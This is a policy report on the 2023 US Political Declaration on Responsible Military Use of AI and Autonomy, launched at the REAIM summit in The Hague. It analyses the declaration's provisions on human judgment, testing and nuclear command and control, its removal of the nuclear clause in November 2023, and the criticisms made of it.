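# Bonnie Jenkins's launch of the US Political Declaration on military AI at the 2023 REAIM summit

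## The summit in The Hague and what Jenkins said

On 16 February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. A political declaration is a public statement of intent by governments that creates no legal obligation. The declaration set out twelve practices for armed forces that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI), including one on human control of nuclear weapons decisions. The United States hoped that other governments would endorse it, and issued a revised version in November 2023. This report calls the two versions the February text and the November text.

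Jenkins held her post from July 2021 to December 2024 and oversaw the State Department's bureaus for arms control, nonproliferation and political-military affairs, according to Meridian's biography *T.H. Bonnie Jenkins*. In The Hague she spoke to the ministers' session of the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted with South Korea on 15 and 16 February. In *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin traces the summit to a 2021 decision by the Dutch parliament, which told the government to take a leading role in setting global norms for military AI.

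About 2,000 people attended the summit, including officials, military officers, company representatives, academics and campaigners. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes some 25 open panels over two days and a closed meeting of 80 states on the second. The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, opened the summit and pointed to the use of drones and cyberattacks in the war in Ukraine. He also invoked the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907, where governments negotiated early treaties on the conduct of war (Hoekstra, *Speech Minister Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit*, 2023).

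### The deadlock in Geneva

Before the summit, governments had discussed military AI almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Their main forum is an expert group that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Informal talks began in Geneva in 2014, and states set up the expert group in 2016. The group drafted eleven non-binding guiding principles by 2019 and made little headway afterwards.

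The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a result that all the others want. Austria, most Latin American governments and the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mainly developing countries, favour a treaty banning or tightly restricting autonomous weapons. Many want it to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force. *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2023) contrasts them with the United States, the United Kingdom and many of their allies, which prefer voluntary codes of conduct. Russia also opposes a treaty. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reports that a clear majority of states wants binding rules.

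Both camps accept that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. The law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, to call off attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions to spare civilians.

The United States argued that it was too early to open treaty talks. In written answers to Breaking Defense in March 2023, the U.S. State Department (2023) said that negotiations would probably fail because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. It wanted the expert group first to spell out what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, which a later treaty would need anyway. The argument is reasonable, since states can't ban something until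 they agree on what it is. But the United States was itself a party to the disagreement, and under a consensus rule a state that opposes a treaty can delay talks indefinitely by insisting that preliminary questions be settled first. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, a Reuters report from the summit, wrote instead that powerful countries feared legal limits would put them at a disadvantage to their rivals.

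At the group's May 2023 session, three months after the summit, negotiating by consensus weakened the text. The chair's draft required those responsible for an autonomous weapon to be able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable it. The United States and the United Kingdom objected that humanitarian law contains no such requirement. The final sentence dropped the word "human" and affirmed only that "control" is needed to comply with the law. The chair had also included reliability, explainability and traceability in the draft. Boulanin noticed that the states that objected most strongly, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, had already adopted principles of this kind at home. They were willing to hold their own forces to these standards as a matter of policy, but did not want them in a document about what the law requires.

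### From Pentagon policy to a declaration

The American policy, called "responsible AI", began with the Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. Under these principles, personnel remain answerable for what AI systems do, and developers try to limit unintended bias. The people who build and operate a system should understand how it works and be able to audit it. The department tests each system for a defined use, and operators must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

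The department assigned its offices tasks under these principles in a 2021 memorandum and a June 2022 implementation plan. In January 2023, three weeks before the summit, the Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomy in weapon systems. NATO's members had adopted principles in October 2021 that closely resemble the American ones. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, said in remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio that the likeness was "not an accident".

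In the February text, the United States presented the same policy to every other government and widened its scope. The declaration covers any use of AI by armed forces, from targeting to logistics and personnel management, while the CCW group deals with weapons. The U.S. State Department called the declaration complementary to the group's talks in Geneva but independent of them.

### "Responsible speed"

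In her keynote, Jenkins described the American approach as "responsible speed". She said that efforts to harness the benefits of AI had to go together with safe and responsible behaviour consistent with the law of war. The phrase implies that armed forces will adopt AI quickly, and leaves open only how carefully they will do so. Many supporters of a treaty first ask whether some uses should be allowed at all.

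Jenkins wanted the technology partly for humanitarian reasons. Klare reports her saying that "AI capabilities will increase accuracy and precision in the use of force" and that this would strengthen the law's protections for civilians. She acknowledged that AI could also malfunction or have unintended consequences. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, was more cautious when she made nearly the same remark to the Conference on Disarmament in May, saying "could" instead of "will". Greater precision protects civilians only if the system identifies its targets correctly. At the CCW meeting in March, Austria, Pakistan and others rejected the argument outright as applied to autonomous weapons and warned of needless civilian deaths.

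Jenkins also argued for norms, which are shared expectations about conduct that states follow without a binding treaty. "We have an obligation to create strong norms of responsible behavior," she said, as Corder (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*. She added that such norms had to account for how military uses of AI would change in the coming years. Lauren Sanders, a researcher at the University of Queensland, made a similar argument in Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?*, saying that the field moves fast and that states find treaties hard to update.

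The weakness of norms is that nobody can be sure who is keeping to them. Jenkins acknowledged this in the Government of the Netherlands' *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023* (2023), saying "we're hoping, I guess, that countries will be responsible" in developing these systems. "But we don't know that." Governments cannot readily inspect the software in each other's weapons, so they depend heavily on what others choose to disclose. That may be why Jenkins, in an email quoted in Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023), listed transparency and communication among the declaration's aims, along with a lower risk of inadvertent conflict and escalation.

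Jenkins hoped the declaration could be "a focal point for international cooperation". According to Just Security's paraphrase of her keynote, it would remain an American document for the time being but could start a process in which the United States sought comments from other governments. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she said, according to Reuters (2023). On Twitter the same day, she wrote of "rules of the road" for military AI and again welcomed any interested country, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*.

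Her colleagues had taken a different tone when they briefed reporters the day before. A senior defense official contrasted the American approach with "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China". A State Department official, who wanted backers in Asia and Latin America as well as NATO, worried that many governments would dismiss the subject as "just a great power competition issue". The defense official's remark made this problem worse, because it presented a declaration that every state was invited to join as a rebuke to two of them. That gave governments that prefer not to choose between Washington and Beijing a reason to hesitate.

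### The Call to Action

The Dutch hosts issued a separate statement, the Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), on the same day. In the first sixteen of its 25 points, supporters mostly recognise, note or affirm something, and in the other nine they mostly invite or encourage action. They concede that they cannot fully anticipate the effects of military AI, and they promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". They invite states to draw up national strategies and share good practice. In a point close to Jenkins's "responsible speed", they say that armed forces that adopt AI too late may be at a disadvantage, while those that adopt it before enough testing may cause inadvertent harm.

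Another point supports human oversight of AI systems, with the caveat that people have limited time and capacity for it. A government could read that as an admission that people supervise fast systems badly and need better safeguards, or equally as permission to supervise them less. The document does not contain the words "weapon" or "nuclear".

The February text has a narrower audience than the Call to Action and is much more specific. The United States addressed it only to states and listed what they "should" do, such as conduct legal reviews and put senior officials in charge of high-consequence systems. States that endorse the declaration also undertake to carry out these practices, describe their commitment publicly and promote the practices abroad. Supporters of the Call to Action commit themselves to little beyond further dialogue. Just Security pointed out that neither document mentions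 the other, but speakers on the day treated them as connected. At the closing event, the Dutch minister Wopke Hoekstra thanked the United States for having "already responded to our call to action" (*Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, 2023), and Jenkins spoke of "the spirit of the summit coming to life".

Neither text has an enforcement mechanism. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, complained to Sterling that states could keep developing military AI as they saw fit, as long as they could call it responsible. To address the open questions, the hosts announced a Global Commission on AI that would clarify definitions and work out the conditions for effective governance, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The 25 points do not mention the commission.

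Counts of the supporters differ. Hoekstra spoke of more than 60 countries in his closing speech, and news agencies reported 60 or more, but the official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names. According to Boulanin, the organisers listed states as supporters unless they actively opted out, which is a reason to put little weight on either figure. It may also explain the difference, since a few governments may have been counted on the day and then asked the hosts to remove them. Some delegations also complained that a small, mainly Western group had drafted the text and circulated it very late.

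The list of countries supporting the Call to Action includes the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom. Russia is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council not on it. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine did not attend either. China's ambassador, Tan Jian, told the summit that countries should oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and work through the United Nations. China could support the Call to Action without abandoning that position, because doing so did not commit it to the American declaration.

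India, Israel, Brazil and South Africa attended but are not on the Dutch list. They had no common position that would explain this. Brazil wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2023, India voted against a UN resolution that mainly put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda and requested a report, and Israel abstained. Wanting a treaty also did not determine how a state responded to the Call to Action. Austria, Brazil and Chile had jointly proposed treaty negotiations at the CCW in 2018, but only Chile is on the list.

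## What the original text asks of armed forces that use AI and autonomy

The February text has an opening paragraph and twelve statements about what states should do. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces all twelve statements, and beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the opening paragraph. In the opening paragraph, endorsing states accept that any use of AI in armed conflict must comply with international humanitarian law, and that armed forces should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". All the statements except the one on nuclear weapons apply to any armed force that uses AI.

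### Definitions and scope

The State Department defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes the department's examples, which include recognising patterns, making predictions and "taking action". The department defined autonomy as a system "operating without further human intervention after activation".

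A system can have AI or autonomy without having both. An old-fashioned naval mine works without human help once laid, but contains no AI. Software that sorts aerial photographs for an analyst uses AI, but a person decides what to do with the results.

The definition of autonomy is so wide that even a thermostat would meet it. For weapons, most of the controversy is about the choice of what to attack, so the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapon systems by that function. The 2012 version specified that they work without further intervention by a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 version drops the word "human", although it still defines an operator as a person.

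The twelve statements never mention autonomous weapon systems by name. The United States thus avoided an argument about definitions that states in the CCW had failed to settle. A government can also endorse the declaration without accepting that any class of weapon needs special rules. The definition is still disputed, even inside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the problem that nobody can agree on what the term means.

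The declaration covers all "military AI capabilities". Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, insist that this phrase covers more than weapons. They list payroll, accounting, recruitment, promotion, intelligence analysis and software that advises commanders. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. Their commentary is on the November text, but the February text uses the same phrase.

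In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, treats this breadth as one of the declaration's main merits. She points out that most civilian AI agreements leave out military uses, and that talks on autonomous weapons deal with only a fraction of them. If an intelligence system wrongly labels a house as a command post and a pilot then bombs it, for example, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply, because a person carried out the attack.

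The declaration's breadth makes it less precise, though. The same sentences have to apply to both a payroll program and a missile, so the drafters relied on words such as "appropriate" and "relevant" and left each government to decide what those words mean in a given case.

### Law and oversight

Three of the eleven statements cover law and oversight. States should take effective steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that their forces use AI only in ways consistent with their obligations under international law. In a legal review, government lawyers examine a new weapon or method of warfare to decide whether the law forbids it. Steene and Jenks explain that the statement refers to "respective obligations" because states have joined different treaties. Two endorsing states could therefore review the same system and reach different conclusions.

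The declaration also says that senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", which include weapons but are not otherwise defined. Steene and Jenks point out that this wording does not cover the use of such systems. Once a system is in service, the declaration relies on the care and training of the people who operate it.

The remaining statement in this group is that states should adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI. Outsiders can then judge a government's conduct against its published principles. But a state need publish only the principles, and can keep its legal reviews, test results and accident reports secret.

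### People

Under the declaration, relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", when they develop, deploy or use military AI. People who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand what it can and cannot do.

The training requirement covers commanders who authorise attacks as well as operators at the screen. This matters because people tend to trust machines too readily and approve their recommendations without much thought, which is called automation bias. The November text names this problem, but the February text does not.

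### Engineering and testing

The five statements on engineering and testing are the most concrete. States should take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. According to Steene and Jenks, the text says "unintended" because an army might deliberately program its promotion software to favour people with language skills. States should also develop military AI with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The February text does not specify who should be able to audit them. Steene and Jenks read the November version as giving access only to a state's own defence personnel, so a foreign government or a human rights group could not demand it.

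Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use, and the armed forces should test its safety, security and effectiveness for that use throughout its life. Testers can't establish that a system works until they know what it is for, because a target-recognition program that performs well in a desert may fail in snow. Kahn warns that AI is often brittle, working flawlessly in trials and then behaving unexpectedly in the field. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its users should monitor it to make sure its critical safety features haven't deteriorated.

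Under the declaration, engineers should also build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that can be disengaged or deactivated if they behave in unintended ways. States should add other safeguards against serious failures, which may come from civilian AI.

Much of this language comes almost unchanged from the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the official text of Directive 3000.09, reprints those principles, including the phrases "unintended bias", "explicit, well-defined uses" and "disengage or deactivate". American forces already had these standards, so the declaration required little of the United States, but endorsing it could mean a good deal of new work for a country with no such policy.

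### Continued talks and exports

The last of the twelve statements commits endorsing states to further discussions, including on how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI. Exports appear in no other statement, and states don't have to refuse a sale or attach conditions to it. This is a weakness, because the buyer may not have endorsed the declaration and may use the system in places and against targets for which the seller never tested it. Directive 3000.09 is no stricter on exports, since it only sends foreign sales of autonomous weapons through the Pentagon's existing approval process.

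### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. The directive requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment when they use force. The February text applies the requirement to how people behave instead of how weapons are designed, and extends it to every kind of military AI.

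The standard requires a person to exercise judgment about the use of force, but does not specify when or which decisions that judgment must cover. It could be "appropriate" for an operator to approve each target, or for a commander to choose an area and a time, launch the weapon, and leave it to find targets there. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 directive did not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must act before each attack can go ahead.

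This flexibility has a practical justification. When missiles are approaching a warship, the crew may have only seconds to respond, and requiring someone to approve each interception could get them killed. But a government can use the same wording to justify much less supervision when there is plenty of time. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The senators' bill would supply one, requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected its targets.

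The directive is more demanding than the February text in several respects. The Pentagon must test weapons under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The February text sets no limits on time or area and no fixed stages for approval.

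Some weapons don't need this senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms.

It also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters, according to Breaking Defense (2023). It determines which systems need an extra review, though an analysis in Lawfare describes a widespread belief, including inside the Pentagon, that it bans some systems.

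The directive may since have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also calls for reliable and controllable systems. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the secretary that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego (2026)). He asked what would protect against these dangers if the update shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

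The February text lets each state decide what level of judgment is appropriate, so the United States could lower its own standard by revising the directive and still say that it was following the declaration.

### How meaningful human control differs

Supporters of a treaty want meaningful human control, and Human Rights Watch has set out this idea in the most detail. Its proposed treaty begins with a general duty to maintain such control over the use of force. It would ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without such control, and weapons that pick out human targets from data such as weight, heat or sound. Other weapons that choose their own targets would remain legal, subject to rules that keep people in control of them.

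In principle, someone can exercise judgment without keeping control. A commander might study the terrain and consult a lawyer, then launch a weapon that nobody can recall. The commander may have judged carefully, but whether they still have meaningful control depends on how predictable the weapon is and how tightly its mission limits where and when it can operate.

The standards overlap more in practice than the argument between their supporters suggests. Both allow machines to select some targets, and the directive's limits on time and area resemble those that campaigners want. "Meaningful" is also a vague word, and Human Rights Watch expects negotiators to work out the exact language. The biggest difference is that parties to a treaty would agree on common limits and give up the weapons that exceed them, while the February text leaves each government to set limits for its own forces.

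### An illustrative example: a loitering munition

To see how the statements would work together, suppose an army wants a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. The drone uses a camera and image-recognition software to look for tanks, and dives on any it finds without human approval.

The army's lawyers would first ask whether troops could use the weapon lawfully. They might approve it for open country with few civilians but advise against using it in towns, where the software could mistake a lorry for a tank and an explosion would endanger people nearby. Senior officials would oversee the project because a weapon is a high-consequence application. In the United States, the directive would require two rounds of approval, since its exemption for defensive systems does not cover a drone that hunts for tanks. Under the February text alone,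 a government could choose which officials to involve and when.

The engineers would write down the drone's intended use, such as attacking tanks in open country by day, and test the drone under those conditions. They would document their training images so that auditors could look for gaps. If the army later wanted to use the drone at night or in a forest, it would have to define that use and test the drone for it. Operators would learn which objects the software misidentifies, and commanders when not to rely on it.

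The February text also calls for an ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, though it does not require a person to be able to stop every strike. Engineers could add a radio command to cancel the attack, but an enemy might jam the signal. A timer that ends the mission after twenty minutes would help, as would software that breaks off the attack when its identification of the target is uncertain.

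An army that had done all this could launch the drone in good conscience, even though nobody would see the particular tank before the drone hit it. If the army redesigned the drone to hunt soldiers by their body heat, the Human Rights Watch treaty would ban it. Under the February text, the army would repeat the reviews and tests, and could go ahead if the lawyers and senior officials were satisfied.

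### Criticisms and replies

Campaigners attacked the declaration for this reason. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) objected that the text prohibits nothing, not even weapons that target people, and sets no limits on how long or how far an autonomous weapon may operate or how much force it may use. An official of the campaign called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

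These objections describe the text accurately. The campaign was less fair to complain that the declaration fails to express the need for understandability, reliability and traceability. The declaration doesn't use those words, but its statements on training, testing and auditing address much the same concerns.

Stop Killer Robots also argued that the United States had retreated from its own position at the CCW. The United States had already submitted a proposal with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom for states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. At the May 2023 session, the same six countries and Poland proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles covered prohibited weapons, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, proportionality, precautions and accountability, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration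 on Responsible Military Use*. The expert group did not adopt them.

The comparison partly supports the campaign. The United States addressed prohibited weapons in Geneva but left the subject out of the text it launched in The Hague. However, the Geneva draft articles were meant to clarify existing humanitarian law, and a weapon that this law already forbids should also fail an honest legal review under the February text. The omission mainly makes the February text less clear, since a written prohibition is harder to argue away than a lawyer's confidential opinion. The United States is also unlikely to have abandoned its position in February, because it put forward a version of it again in May. Neither document contains the new bans that the campaign wants.

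In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare called the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but warned that a state could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". The vague wording makes this problem worse than he suggested, because other states must recognise a violation before anyone can punish it, and a government accused of using too little human judgment can reply that it considered the level appropriate.

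Kahn defends the declaration as a confidence-building measure, the kind of arrangement Cold War rivals used to reduce the risk of accidental war. Her examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1975 requirement to give notice of large troop movements. She argues that states that explain their intentions and field reliable systems are less likely to alarm each other or to start a conflict through a malfunction.

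This is a good answer for some of the statements. No army wants drones that attack its own troops, so governments have a selfish reason to test their systems properly, even without a penalty. Their incentive is weaker when the likely victims are civilians in another country, whom campaigners worry about most. The Cold War measures also involved conduct that the other side could observe, such as giving notice of an exercise, whereas Moscow cannot tell whether the Pentagon has audited its training data. Kahn accepts that the declaration is only a first step and wants states to find a way to measure progress.

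In *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Depp defended the declaration's vagueness. He argued that broad wording is a strength in a declaration intended to build norms, because many countries can easily agree to it. He is probably right that stricter language would have put some governments off. But endorsing a text that is easy to accept reveals less about how a state will behave. Depp did not expect the wording to win support by itself, and warned that without a serious American effort the declaration "could easily die on the vine".

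## The provision on human control of nuclear weapons decisions

Under the second of the February text's twelve statements, states should "maintain human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The clause applies to nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to use nuclear weapons or to stop. Only nine states have or are presumed to have nuclear weapons, so for every other government, endorsing the clause meant agreeing to a rule about other states' weapons.

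### Where the wording came from

The State Department took the phrase almost unchanged from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated 29 July 2022 that France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote for a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are these three, Russia and China. In the paper, the three governments promised to keep human control over their own weapons and called this long-standing policy. The February text turned their promise into a standard for all states.

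The US Department of Defense had made nearly the same commitment in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of American nuclear policy released in October 2022. The department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The February 2023 declaration does not mention termination, though its reference to decisions "concerning" nuclear weapons employment is broad enough to include it.

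Both 2022 documents also address how much time leaders have to decide. The three governments said they had procedures to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. The Pentagon added that it did not rely on launching its missiles while under attack, because its forces could survive a first strike and respond later. The February declaration kept the commitment to human control but omitted the one about time.

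### What the words require

The phrase "human control and involvement" is looser than "in the loop", which requires a person to act before an attack can go ahead. Control suggests that someone can refuse, while involvement may mean only that someone takes part. The clause calls for both but doesn't specify how much of either. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) point out in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear-armed states differ in how they authorise the use of these weapons and how much they disclose, which makes a common definition hard to write.

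Most of what the clause covers comes from the words "informing and executing". Executing a decision includes transmitting the order and launching the weapon. Informing it includes detecting an attack, judging whether the warning is genuine and presenting the leader with options. If the clause covered only the final decision, software could do all of this earlier work alone. The clause applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

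The declaration does not define "sovereign decisions". The Pentagon could refer to decisions by the president, but three governments writing a joint paper needed a term that fit all their chains of command. The word "sovereign" probably also reassured nuclear-armed states that accepting the clause would give nobody else a say in their decisions.

The clause therefore rules out a machine that decides to launch, and one that fires automatically when its sensors indicate an attack. It also rules out a system that carries out a leader's order with no one else involved, if transmitting and executing that order are critical actions. It does not rule out AI that sorts radar and satellite data and alerts an analyst to a possible missile.

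Some press reports made the clause sound much stricter than it is. DefenseScoop wrote that it would keep AI from "having any involvement in nuclear weapons employment". According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023), people would have to control "all actions concerning nuclear weapons". Both are wrong, because the clause requires human participation only in critical actions and does not exclude software. Britain, which helped write the original phrase, had promised in June 2022 to keep political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it probably expected to use some AI in those systems.

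US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, also uses AI. Its head told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, where they help analyse large streams of data (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). The clause would allow this as long as people controlled the critical steps.

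### The false alarm of 1983

The Washington Examiner's report on the launch of the declaration, *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, retold the story of Stanislav Petrov. He was the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported an incoming American strike. Petrov suspected a malfunction and delayed telling his superiors. Thirty years later, he told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second of delay left the country's leaders less time. When nothing had happened after 23 minutes, he knew the alarm was false.

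If the clause had applied that night, it would have allowed the machine's alarm. It would also allow a modern AI system in the same role, because an officer would still check the result before anyone acted on it.

Petrov's task was to judge whether the warning was real. Few actions are more critical to informing a decision to retaliate, so on the most natural reading of the clause, the Soviet Union would have broken it by replacing him with software that sent every alarm straight to the leadership. The word "informing" would add nothing if it were enough for the leaders receiving the alarm to be human, as a government might argue.

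The clause would not have given Petrov any more time. Better software might have spotted the error sooner and spared him the wait, or it might have presented the false attack so quickly and with such high confidence that he reported it at once. If he had, the clause would have required human leaders to decide on a response and human crews to help carry it out, but they could have met both requirements and still started a nuclear war over a faulty signal.

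An officer who trusted the computer would have satisfied the clause as well as Petrov did. Su and colleagues warn of this automation bias, and also of operators who trust an AI system too little and dismiss a genuine warning. The February text's separate statement on training would help with both problems. The clause is still worth having, because people can't doubt a warning they never see.

### First reactions

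The clause was among the better-received parts of the declaration. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst at George Mason University who attended the summit, told Corder that including it was important because nuclear weapons were "easily the highest risk you possibly have" from autonomy. Kahn praised it on Twitter as a promise that there would "ALWAYS be positive human control over any nuclear weapons", though the United States could not promise this on behalf of other countries. Gizmodo called the declaration as a whole vague and toothless but described the nuclear clause as perhaps its most notable point.

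The Arms Control Association, which works on nuclear weapons, focused on autonomous weapons in its statement that day and did not discuss the clause. But a week earlier, its senior fellow Michael Klare had published a report urging American, Chinese and Russian officials to meet and consider limits on automated decision-making tied to nuclear command systems. He wanted the governments with the largest stake to negotiate with each other, whereas the US had included the subject in a declaration meant for all countries.

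### Why the November text left it out

The clause is not among the ten measures in the November text, which Steene and Jenks reproduce in full. Jenkins explained why at the United Nations on 13 November 2023, in remarks quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. She said that many governments had welcomed the clause, but consultations had shown that they needed to discuss the link between AI and nuclear weapons much further. The United States removed the clause so that it would not be a "stumbling block" for states that might endorse the declaration.

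Jenkins did not say which states had objected or why. According to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that wants these weapons abolished may feel that a rule about who should control their use implies that some uses are acceptable.

Jenkins's account confirms that the United States dropped the clause to win endorsements, but not that countries objected to it for the reason Depp gives. The US State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction in the Hemisphere* (2024), the transcript of a press briefing by Mallory Stewart, offers some indirect support for Depp. Stewart had just met officials from 27 countries in the Americas, some of whom argued for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. She said that for many countries, getting rid of the weapons would take care of the risk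 completely, and she insisted that reducing risks was no substitute for disarmament. She was answering the kind of objection that Depp describes, though she was not talking about the clause.

Lawfare sees the removal as a sign that China was not the only state wary of committing itself, though it admits that nobody outside the talks knows which governments resisted. China endorsed neither version of the declaration, so its objections alone can't explain a change the United States made to attract other states.

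Depp thinks the clause would have restrained the endorsing states from taking unnecessary risks, but it is hard to see which states he means. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, and none of the other six nuclear-armed states endorsed the declaration. Dropping the clause did not change American policy either. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, reaffirmed in early November 2023 the commitment to keep a human in the loop. But the United States lost a chance to have dozens of governments publicly endorse the norm, which might have put some pressure on Russia and China.

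### Taking it to the nuclear powers

Depp proposed that the United States pursue the clause elsewhere, above all with the other four NPT nuclear-weapon states. The five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5) and hold regular talks on nuclear issues. He suggested that the three Western powers seek support among the other NPT members if Russia and China refused. India, Pakistan and Israel could join the 2022 statement or issue their own policies. Depp cited Kahn for the broader point that the declaration could not be the only step.

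The proposal makes sense because these governments control the weapons, and a rule for their use raises no problem of principle for states that already have them. But the United States had already tried it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, proposed a human in the loop as one of several measures for the P5, but the five did not reach consensus, according to the US State Department's *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the pledge, Fox News reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) found that the P5's official dialogue still did not cover AI and nuclear weapons.

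Talks with China alone had also disappointed Washington. Before Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023, the press reported that the two might agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. They did not even set up formal talks on the subject. Lawfare suggests that China may have valued the offer less because it came from a rival and because the United States would have conceded nothing new. It adds that such a promise is very hard to verify. A foreign government can count missile silos from space, but it can't see whether an officer reads a warning before the system passes it on.

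### The wording after 2023

The Blueprint for Action from the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, repeated the 2022 wording and called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement. The Carnegie Council (2024) counted 61 countries that endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended but did not sign, although it had supported the Call to Action in The Hague. The Blueprint was a non-binding declaration, though Fortune's headline for an AFP report, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), made it sound like a treaty.

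The Seoul summit casts some doubt on Depp's explanation, because many governments there accepted the wording that the United States had removed ten months earlier. Those that objected in 2023 may not have endorsed the Blueprint, or they may have found the clause easier to accept in a summit document than in an American one.

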